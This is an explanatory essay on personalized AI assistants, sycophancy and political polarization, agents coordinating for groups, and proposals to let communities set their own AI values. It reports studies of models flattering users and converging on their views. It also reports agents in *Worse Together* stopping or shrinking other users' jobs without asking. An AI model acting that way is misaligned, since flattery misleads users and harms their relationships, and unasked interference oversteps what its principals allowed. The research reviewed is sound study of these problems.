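A user can write standing instructions, such as a request for advice in keeping with a religion, and the software adds them to every conversation. With memory, the software summarizes earlier conversations and adds the summary to new ones. A stored profile describes the user based on other sources, such as a questionnaire or a connected app. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind experiment in which a model turned questionnaire scores into phrases such as "likes mental challenges". These methods all leave the model itself unchanged, whereas per-user training adjusts it towards the kinds of replies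 that one person has rated highly.

Personalizing an assistant often makes it agree more with its user, though it doesn't have to. A devout user may want an assistant that knows her faith and still argues with her. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested the effect in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They collected two weeks of ordinary queries from 38 American students, then asked five models for personal advice with and without that context. A memory profile made replies more agreeable by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference in Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1, so developers can apparently avoid the problem.

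### A jurisdiction of one

Tiebout remarked that with unlimited towns, each person could become his own municipal government. A personalized assistant gives its user nearly that much control over the rules of a conversation. She decides what tone it takes, which subjects it avoids and which moral assumptions it starts from, without having to persuade anyone or move house.

However, unlike a move to another town, an assistant's shift towards a user's politics may happen without her knowledge. The audit *AI Pandering* (2026) used language models to play users with various political outlooks who never stated their ideology. ChatGPT and Grok still adjusted how far they agreed, which news sources they recommended and how confidently they stated the same facts. In 60% to 90% of conversations, they converged on the user's starting view. Real users may reveal less about their politics than these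 simulated ones. Among Jain and colleagues' participants, 71% said that GPT 4.1 Mini had understood their politics at least somewhat accurately, and only 45% said this of Claude Sonnet 4. The models shifted their political explanations towards a user's views only when they had guessed those views correctly.

A jurisdiction of one also has no other members to object. In the invented town of Easton, one resident in ten still opposes Sunday trading even after the dissenters swap places. An assistant that mirrors its user gives her no such disagreement. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) point out in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that this can go unnoticed, because a company that looks at all its assistant's answers together may see the whole range of public opinion even though each user has seen only her own views.

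A person who uses a personalized assistant still lives under the same laws as her neighbours. If she wants shops to close on Sundays, an assistant that agrees with her doesn't change the law. People benefit from moving or from local self-rule mainly because the rules they live under become closer to the ones they want, and personalization can't do this outside the conversation. She and her neighbours still have to settle the town's rules together, and the assistant's effect on her opinions may make that harder.

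### Agreeable assistants and extreme views

In AI research, sycophancy means a system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied its effect on political opinions in three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*.

In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to affirm people's views on gun control and another to question them. A third version discussed gun control without special instructions, and a fourth talked about cats and dogs. Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the affirming chatbot made people's views 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points, while the questioning one made views 2.28 points less extreme. The chatbot without special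 instructions had no significant effect on extremity, so these results don't show that every assistant makes people's views more extreme.

The second experiment extended the test to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third separated flattery from information by using some chatbots that supplied facts and others that only approved or objected (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). One-sided facts did the most to make people more extreme, while validation made the conversation enjoyable. One-sided arguments are also a common explanation of group polarization. An assistant that stops flattering users but still selects facts to suit them would therefore leave much of the problem in place.

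People also judged the affirming chatbot to be unbiased and the disagreeing one to be highly biased. If they look for a neutral assistant and rely on their own impression, they may pick one that favors their views.

True but selected information can mislead even a careful reasoner. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a sycophantic assistant as drawing its examples from *p*(*d* | *h*\*), the distribution of data *d* if the user's hypothesis *h*\* were true, instead of from the real process. Suppose a hidden rule allows any number, but a user thinks it may allow only even numbers and gives each possibility a 50% chance. An even number is twice as likely under her hypothesis as under the real rule. If the assistant shows her three even numbers and she takes them for random examples, her confidence in her hypothesis rises to 8/9, or about 89%. Three truly random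 examples would include an odd number seven times in eight, which would prove her wrong. In an experiment on discovering rules, people who used a standard GPT model became 5.4 points more confident over three rounds.

Knowing about the slant may not fully protect users. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* presents a formal model in which users who expect flattery can discount it but still learn less, because the advice varies less with the facts.

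### Quarrels with other people

Sycophancy can also affect how people treat someone they have fallen out with. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first found that 11 leading models approved of what users had done 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of a set of Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

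The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, people imagined being at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either approved of their conduct or criticized it. In the third, people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot.

| After an approving reply, compared with one that didn't approve | Imagined disputes | Real quarrels |
|---|---|---|
| How far people felt in the right | 62% and 43% higher | 25% higher |
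| Willingness to apologize or otherwise repair things | 28% and 21% lower | 10% lower |

Neither a warmer tone nor telling people that a human had written the reply made a difference. People trusted the approving chatbot more and were more eager to use it again. In an earlier version of the study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), approving replies mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often, which may explain the effect. But the experiments recorded what people intended, not whether they apologized. In the imagined disputes, some of the difference may also come from the critical reply making people more contrite rather than the approving one making them stubborn.

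*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder result from a test with 1,099 people. One conversation with a sycophantic assistant did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral chatbot did.

The main experiment lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants. Those with an agreeable assistant ended up slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those with a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with other people. They also became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the assistant as to friends and family. When another 500 people tried unlabelled agreeable, neutral and challenging assistants, 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one.

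The assistants in that three-week experiment kept no memory between conversations, so personalization can't explain the result. Akbulut and colleagues tested personalization by giving 992 people relationship advice on five consecutive days. Some talked to an assistant with memory, some to one with a profile and some to one with neither. How close people felt to the assistant and how useful they found it changed mainly with repeated use rather than personalization, though personalization did affect how they sought advice and shared information. Agreement therefore looks like the greater danger, and personalization matters partly because it can increase agreement.

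### AI conversations that reduce disagreement

Assistants can also change minds in the other direction. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2024 that dialogues with an AI system durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine such trials. Correcting a false belief helps when that belief causes the dispute. If someone opposes a vaccination law because he thinks the vaccine contains a tracking device, a correction may end his argument with a neighbour, but it won't if he objects because he thinks the state has no right to compel anyone.

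For disputes about values, mediation may work better than correction. In a 2024 experiment by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, people in Britain wrote their opinions on a contested question, and a language model drafted a statement that the whole group might accept, then revised it after they criticized it. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) cites this work as evidence that AI can bridge opposing opinions better than human mediators while accounting for dissenters. Because such a system works for the whole group, it has to address every member's objections, which a personal assistant can ignore.

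A chatbot can also correct people's ideas about their opponents. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, talking with a chatbot that posed as an opponent who agreed with them shrank the distance people saw between the two parties' positions by 9.6 points, about a fifth of the original gap. Like the gain in warmth, this effect didn't last. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), 527 American partisans practised political arguments, some for their own side and some for the other, and the effects on their attitudes to the other side depended on how the dialogue worked.

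These benefits require people to accept a conversation that challenges them. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT. They found that it persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased. People tend to see bias in a chatbot that disagrees with them, so those who most need correcting may be the quickest to dismiss it or switch to another assistant.

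Giving everyone the same assistant is also dangerous, because a biased one could reduce disagreement by pulling everyone towards the view its maker prefers. *Just a few chats with a biased AI* (Petrova, 2025) reports that people moved towards a chatbot's political slant regardless of their own party.

### One agent each, or one for everyone

AI agents can book appointments, spend money or run computer jobs for a user, which brings them into contact with other people's agents. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) asked whether a group does better when each member has their own agent or when one agent serves them all. They tested up to five models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-sol and Qwen3.8-max, in 77 scenarios across four simulated settings. In each scenario, the users wanted different things from a resource too small to satisfy everyone.

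The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 and, after the slash, the less capable Claude Sonnet 5. Separate agents could message each other.

| Setting | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing an overnight budget for AI use | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Programmers sharing test machines before a deadline | Value of the changes that got in, as a share of the best possible | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
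| Urgent patients calling a fully booked clinic | Patient seen in time and the displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% / 74.2% | 70.5% / 65.3% |
| Friends placing a group order or booking | One user's special request honoured | About twice as often as with separate agents | |

When separate agents couldn't message each other, they did far worse in the research setting, reaching 7% and 2% of the best possible result, and they rarely honoured the special request in the group orders. In the clinic, though, they often did as well as agents that could message each other, or better, because they could still read shared patient notes.

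The agents failed for different reasons in different settings. Fewer of the researchers' agents took part as the group grew. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents did something in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually had higher group scores, but the interference could well have angered the people whose work disappeared.

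In the clinic, the gap between single agents and teams was widest when facts about a patient arrived over several calls. In those cases, GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 92.6% of the time as a single agent and 56.9% as a team. But missing information didn't cause every failure. Opus 5 agents often had all the facts and still booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. In the group orders, the agent that paid had almost always been sent the special request, but the message reached it before it paid in only 47% to 67% of runs.

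Fairly simple changes helped. Clearer instructions about booking raised the clinic teams to 95.3% and 91.8%, above the single agent. Software that blocked payment until an agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the failed Opus 5 group orders, compared with 46% from simply rerunning them. The researchers' agents did better with a team leader, and in groups of four or eight they beat the single agent if the leader ranked jobs by value. But when Opus 5 agents knew the release manager's order of priorities, the programmers' teams did about as well without a leader, so a shared rule can partly replace a shared authority.

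Paliskara and colleagues measured coordination rather than opinions, and nobody in their scenarios disputed what mattered most. The researchers defined success in every setting, and for the research and programming teams they assigned a value to each piece of work. People who disagree about values may reject any such standard, in which case they would first have to agree on who sets the priorities for a single agent or a team leader. The researchers also designed the scenarios to create competition, so the results don't show how often ordinary users' agents will interfere with each other.

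### From one chat to years of use

The experiments measured small changes over minutes or weeks, so forecasting the effect on a whole society requires further assumptions. If every weekly chat with an agreeable assistant added 2.68 points of extremity, the total after a year would be 139 points, which is impossible on a percentage scale. The effect must level off or fade, but no experiment shows when.

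Everyday use may also offer few chances for political influence. Velez and colleagues ran an eight-week field experiment in which 3,160 American voters used a chatbot for ordinary purposes. For some of them, the chatbot quietly argued against their opinion of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Their views moved by only 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved other participants' views by 0.36, about ten times as much.

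Four in ten people given the secretly persuasive chatbot never encountered its argument, even after the researchers added features to steer users towards economic topics. Only 0.04% of conversations on the platform concerned abortion. The experiment tested a chatbot that argued against its users, so it doesn't measure the effect of agreement. But an agreeable assistant can't reinforce someone's opinion on abortion if the subject never comes up. It may have more opportunities to reinforce opinions when people ask for personal advice. Ibrahim and colleagues cite surveys in which 12% of American teenagers and more than 20% of young adults turned to chatbots for personal support.

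Over longer periods, the models themselves could move apart. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, describe a possible spiral in which Democrats and Republicans choose different models, companies train each model on its own users' feedback, and the growing differences attract still more one-sided audiences. They draw on an earlier experiment in which Republicans were more likely to choose Grok and Democrats to choose Claude, even when the researchers paid for accurate answers. They then trained pairs of identical models on artificial feedback, 90% of it from one party or the other. This split was a stress test, not an estimate of how divided users are today. After training, the paired models gave different answers to between 12% and 41% of new questions that divide the parties.

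Nobody has observed the whole spiral outside the researchers' simulation. Companies could prevent it by pooling feedback. In a small test, full pooling cut the share of differing answers from 31.9% to 3.8%. But people who share a model can still get different answers. One model, trained on feedback that named each user's party, answered Democrats and Republicans differently on roughly a fifth of the questions.

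Long-term evidence on people is thin. Nobody appears to have randomly assigned users to an agreeable or a challenging political assistant for a year and tracked their opinions or their feelings about the other side. Companies hold conversation records that cover much longer periods. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that these records reflect ordinary use better than laboratory studies do but can't by themselves establish cause. If a man's questions about immigration grow angrier over two years, his assistant may have encouraged his anger, or he may have changed his mind for other reasons.

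## AI proposals that let communities differ instead of averaging their values

A company that trains one AI model for everyone has to decide whose values the model should follow. Usually it combines the judgments of many people who disagree. Some researchers would instead let communities shape their own AI systems within shared limits. People would then sort themselves among AI systems as well as towns and forums. This could prevent many disputes over how an assistant should behave, but someone would still have to write the shared limits.

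### How one score hides a disagreement

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a common training method in which people compare pairs of replies from a model. A second program learns from their choices to score any reply, and the company trains the model to produce replies with high scores. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that this method assumes everyone's choices reflect one true set of scores. If the raters have different values, the training merges their preferences into a single ranking, although nobody has openly decided how to combine them.

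Suppose a woman asks whether to take a job abroad or stay near her ageing parents, and 100 people compare four possible replies. Half think she should put her career first, and half think she should put her parents first. Both halves prefer a reply that avoids the question to one that gives advice they disagree with.

| Reply | Rank among career-first raters | Rank among parents-first raters | Comparisons won |
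|---|---|---|---|
| Take the job | 1 | 4 | 50% |
| Stay near your parents | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| It depends on your priorities | 2 | 2 | 67% |
| The same, but badly worded | 3 | 3 | 33% |

The vague reply gets the highest score, though it is nobody's first choice. Without the badly worded copy, the three remaining replies would tie, each winning half of its comparisons. Conitzer and colleagues warn that near-copies may be common among chatbot replies and that some standard training methods are very sensitive to them.

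Something similar may happen in real models. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that a model trained to satisfy average preferences may be "well-aligned to no one in particular". They cite research in which ChatGPT's cultural profile matched no real population. They also say developers filter out examples on which raters disagree, which removes evidence of conflict.

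A reply that everyone ranks second is a reasonable compromise if people have to share a single reply. These users don't have to, because the woman's question affects her family and not them.

### Representing views, choosing one, or building separate systems

A single model can represent many views. It might give the woman the best case for each choice. Researchers call this Overton pluralism, after the "Overton window", the range of opinions a society considers acceptable. Or it might advise some people to take the job and others to stay, in proportion to how many people in the population hold each view, which is called distributional pluralism. Neither approach requires people to sort, because everyone uses the same system with the same settings.

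A steerable model can adopt a view that a user or an app maker selects, but the company that owns the model decides which views are available. With separate systems, a church, a school and a web forum can each run their own AI and answer to different people for how it behaves. Both approaches rely on sorting, because people get the values they want only if they, or somebody acting for them, choose the right setting or system.

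*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have so far had limited success in steering models towards the opinions of particular groups, and that standard training can make a model's answers less varied than human opinion. One experimental design connects a general model to small models that each represent one community or perspective. A new community can then join without anyone retraining the general model.

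### Leibo and colleagues' patchwork

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) makes a detailed case for separate AI systems. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, argue that societies stay stable because they have ways of settling conflicts, not because their members share goals. What is appropriate varies from place to place, and people learn it from others' approval and disapproval. For example, a joke that suits a comedy-writing app may be inappropriate in technical support.

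In this design, a large company supplies a general model and remains responsible for basic safety, ethical and legal safeguards. Communities and app makers copy the model and adapt it through written instructions or further training. A comedy-writing assistant for a religiously conservative country would differ from one for a secular country. Members would keep teaching their community's version by approving of its behaviour or objecting to it.

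The proposal cites Tiebout's model as a reason people might be better off choosing among such communities than sharing one generic AI. Sorting could also protect privacy. Someone who opens a comedy app has already shown what kind of language she expects, so the software needs to know less about her.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues developed this into four principles in *Societal and technological progress* (2025): AI systems should have enough information about their context, communities should be able to customize them, the systems should keep adapting, and many overlapping authorities should share control, an arrangement called polycentric governance. They compare society to a patchwork quilt, with courts, legislatures and habits of compromise as the stitches. They fear that imposing one set of values through AI would provoke resistance and weaken trust in institutions. This is plausible,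 but they don't test it.

These proposals also reject the assumption that reasonable people would eventually agree on one ethics if they had enough time and information. More controversially, they extend this to factual questions, because communities also differ in what they accept as evidence. They acknowledge that better information can settle some disagreements. But if each community's AI follows local standards of evidence, people may never hear the correction that would have ended an argument about, say, what a vaccine contains.

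### Who sets which rules

*Positive Alignment* is by researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other institutions, writing as individuals. They want AI to help people flourish as well as avoid harming them. They say a central authority might manage safety rules, but any central attempt to define a good life would end in paternalism or authoritarianism.

Laukkonen and colleagues would therefore divide the work. Governments would set broad goals and license private regulators to develop ways of checking that those goals are met. Independent organizations would offer ready-made sets of values to add to a general model. For example, a parent could buy a "Homeschooling Alignment Package" from an educational charity, and a forum's council could decide how strict its assistant should be. Local or professional groups could write down their own norms, and members who disagreed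 could copy the norms, change them and leave. New bodies would settle disputes between AI agents with different values. They acknowledge that few such institutions have been tried at scale.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, already uses a simpler arrangement. Its published Model Spec describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the October 2026 version, organized around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so the layered arrangement predates it.

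| | Leibo and colleagues | Laukkonen and colleagues | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer limits | The maker of the general model, alongside regulators | Governments and licensed private regulators | OpenAI |
| Local rules | Communities and app makers | Communities and suppliers of ready-made values | Developers |
| Individual choices | Users choose a community and give feedback | Users choose among systems and sets of values | Users give instructions |
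| Conflicts | Courts, legislatures and negotiation | New forms of arbitration, alongside existing institutions | OpenAI's ranking of whose instructions take priority |

### When people have to share a system

Conitzer and colleagues compare the choice between one AI system and several to a group of friends who can't agree on a restaurant. Splitting up may be better than dragging a minority somewhere it hates, but the friends may also split up when most of them would have been happy to eat together. Some institutions can't split. If the US federal government wants an AI system that affects every citizen, adopting two would be like dividing the country. Separate AIs may also have to deal with each other and could come into conflict, so Conitzer and colleagues suggest avoiding AIs with competing goals where possible.

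People who share a system need a way to combine their preferences. Reasonable methods can give different results from the same votes, so whoever picks the method can decide the outcome. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 voters rank options A, B and C. C wins if each option earns points for its place in every ranking. A wins if the option with the fewest first places drops out and its supporters' votes pass to their next choice. B wins if the options are compared in pairs and the narrowest majority is ignored when the majorities contradict each other.

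Averaging also gives raters a reason to exaggerate. Suppose one rater thinks a reply deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. If she reports 0 instead, the average falls from 5 to 4, closer to what she wants. The median, the middle score, is 6 either way. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys research on when training methods provably violate basic requirements for combining preferences. Better methods could make a shared model fairer, but the model still couldn't give both halves of the hundred raters the advice they prefer.

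### Spillovers between communities

A community's AI can affect people who never chose it, much as abortion pills mailed across state lines led states that had chosen different laws to sue each other. The comparison is weak for an assistant that only answers its members' questions about marriage or prayer, but much stronger for an AI agent that screens job applicants, negotiates rents or writes to strangers, because the applicants, tenants and strangers have to live with the results. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, gives the example of crime-prediction software, which the communities it affects most have the least power to correct.

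Leibo and colleagues reply that when a person's AI deals with somebody else, the group's norms, not the owner's settings, determine what is appropriate. That helps when both people belong to the same group. But Leibo and colleagues also discuss a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. If the baker's AI agent turned down an order from the couple's agent, the baker's community might approve and the couple's might not.

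For such cases, they rely on courts, negotiation and compromise. Laukkonen and colleagues would add arbitration between agents, and technical standards that let agents make commitments others can verify. These could keep a dispute from escalating, but a court that rules on the cake has to apply one rule to both communities. Agents can also clash without disagreeing over values, as they did in *Worse Together*.

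### Minorities inside a community

Regional self-rule sometimes lets a local majority exclude smaller groups, and a community that controls its own AI could do the same. The evidence on killing in those regions has little bearing on chatbots, but the majority may have a similar reason to keep control, especially if the AI affects something members need, such as schooling, a job or the right to post in a forum. However, an adult with her own phone can consult another assistant in private, an option she doesn't have with a region's land law.

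Children have less freedom to do this. The parent would choose the homeschooling package, and the child might not know that other versions existed. Nozick could not solve this problem for his separate communities, and software doesn't solve it either.

Averaging can also erase disagreements within a community. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a two-year project with 30 community organizations to train an image generator to depict inclusive public spaces. Participants proposed 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, such as safety and comfort. The project then used majority votes to turn people's judgments into training data.

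Evaluators preferred the trained model to the original more often than the reverse, but they often chose neither. Some may have found the images equally good, while others may have been torn between criteria. Mushkani argues that, besides a model that gives varied results, people need a say in the categories and in how judgments are combined, and a right to have both revised.

Laukkonen and colleagues answer that dissenters could leave with a copy of the community's AI and change it. Copying software is much easier than dividing land, so this is a better remedy than most regional minorities have. It helps pupils and employees less, because they can't replace the AI that marks their work or sets their shifts without leaving the school or job.

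### The real cost of switching

Leibo and colleagues concede that people with close ties to a community may find it too hard to leave, which would violate Tiebout's assumption of free movement. Few of the X users who announced that they were leaving over privacy actually stopped posting. This evidence probably applies fairly well to a forum's shared assistant, since leaving it may mean leaving friends, but less well to a private assistant, which a person can replace without losing touch with anyone.

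A private assistant can also become hard to replace because it may have years of notes about its user and access to her email and calendar. The new Model Spec says that past conversations and memories should help a model understand what a user wants, so a user who switches assistants without transferring them may get worse help for a while.

Proponents describe two changes that could make leaving a community easier. Leibo and colleagues expect people to belong to many communities at once, as they now use many phone apps, so they would lose less by leaving one. Laukkonen and colleagues want common technical standards for agents and platforms, mainly so that different systems can work together. Similar standards could let users take their records to a new provider.

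Making it easier to switch could also weaken voice. Leibo and colleagues describe a community's AI as a public good, because everyone benefits when members correct it but each would rather have others do the work. They think some members will make the effort anyway because it shows they belong. But if leaving is easy, the members who care most about the AI's behaviour may leave instead of correcting it, as Hirschman warned.

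People also choose AI systems for price and capability, much as most people who moved to Florida did so for reasons other than politics. A programmer who wants the best code may accept a model whose values she dislikes. This would make people sort less sharply by values, but it would also leave more of them with a system whose values don't suit them.

### Who sets the outer limits

Critics of Nozick and Kukathas argued that an authority protecting separate communities cannot avoid imposing values of its own. The argument applies almost unchanged to AI, because it depends on the communities needing common rules, whether or not they are physical places. With AI, however, a private company such as OpenAI may set those rules, and its users can't vote it out as they could a government.

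Leibo and colleagues consider an extremist social network that tells its chatbot to deny the Holocaust. They ask whether the company that makes the general model should stop this, or whether doing so would be an abuse of power. They conclude that no single answer fits every such case, but the company takes a side whichever it chooses. They also argue in their 2025 paper that supposedly neutral moral principles carry the assumptions of a particular tradition. If so, the ethical safeguards that their design leaves to the company carry such assumptions too.

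OpenAI says it does not want control of AI to rest with a few people. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls for AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". Laukkonen and colleagues report that the company surveyed more than a thousand people around the world and changed parts of the Model Spec where their opinions differed from its policies. The company had the final say, and it rejected some of their proposals, perhaps wisely, because of the risks. These included custom political content and erotica.

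A rival company, Anthropic, went further in an experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. A demographically representative group of about a thousand people drafted principles for a model, and the researchers then trained one to follow them. This process still aggregated people's values, but the public could see how it worked. The model showed less social bias than before and performed equally well on standard tests.

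Proponents can also reply that no single company has to set the limits for everyone. Laukkonen and colleagues want many general models with different origins, and expect most experiments to use open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. But someone who can modify a model may also be able to remove its safeguards. Mastodon's developers similarly could not stop Gab from using their software. Governments may also impose their own limits. Chinese law, for example, requires generative AI to follow the Communist Party's "core socialist values".

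Competition between AI companies therefore helps people who find one company's limits too strict, but it does little for people who need every system to observe the same limit, such as potential victims of a weapon built with AI help.

### What communities would still decide together

These proposals still require some aggregation, but they reduce the number of questions that everyone has to settle together. In the example of the job abroad, separate systems could give each of the 100 raters the advice they favour without affecting anyone outside their families. That improves on a vague reply that nobody ranked first, and the same approach could work for tone, humour and religious teaching.

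Letting communities set their own AI rules doesn't work when a user asks for help making a dangerous virus, because the victims could belong to any community. A common rule on such requests would be fairly easy to agree on. People will find it harder to agree on what a school's AI may hide from pupils, or whether a landlord's AI agent may turn away tenants of another faith. Laukkonen and colleagues accept that where values are fundamentally opposed, designing AI means choosing between them. They would favour values that leave room for liberty and pluralism, so a community that rejects both would be overruled.

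Letting communities differ could satisfy most people if they mainly resent bland or culturally foreign advice. If they mainly object to what other people's AI systems do, most of the conflict would remain. The choice of voting method would then matter more than before, because nobody could escape a common rule by switching systems.
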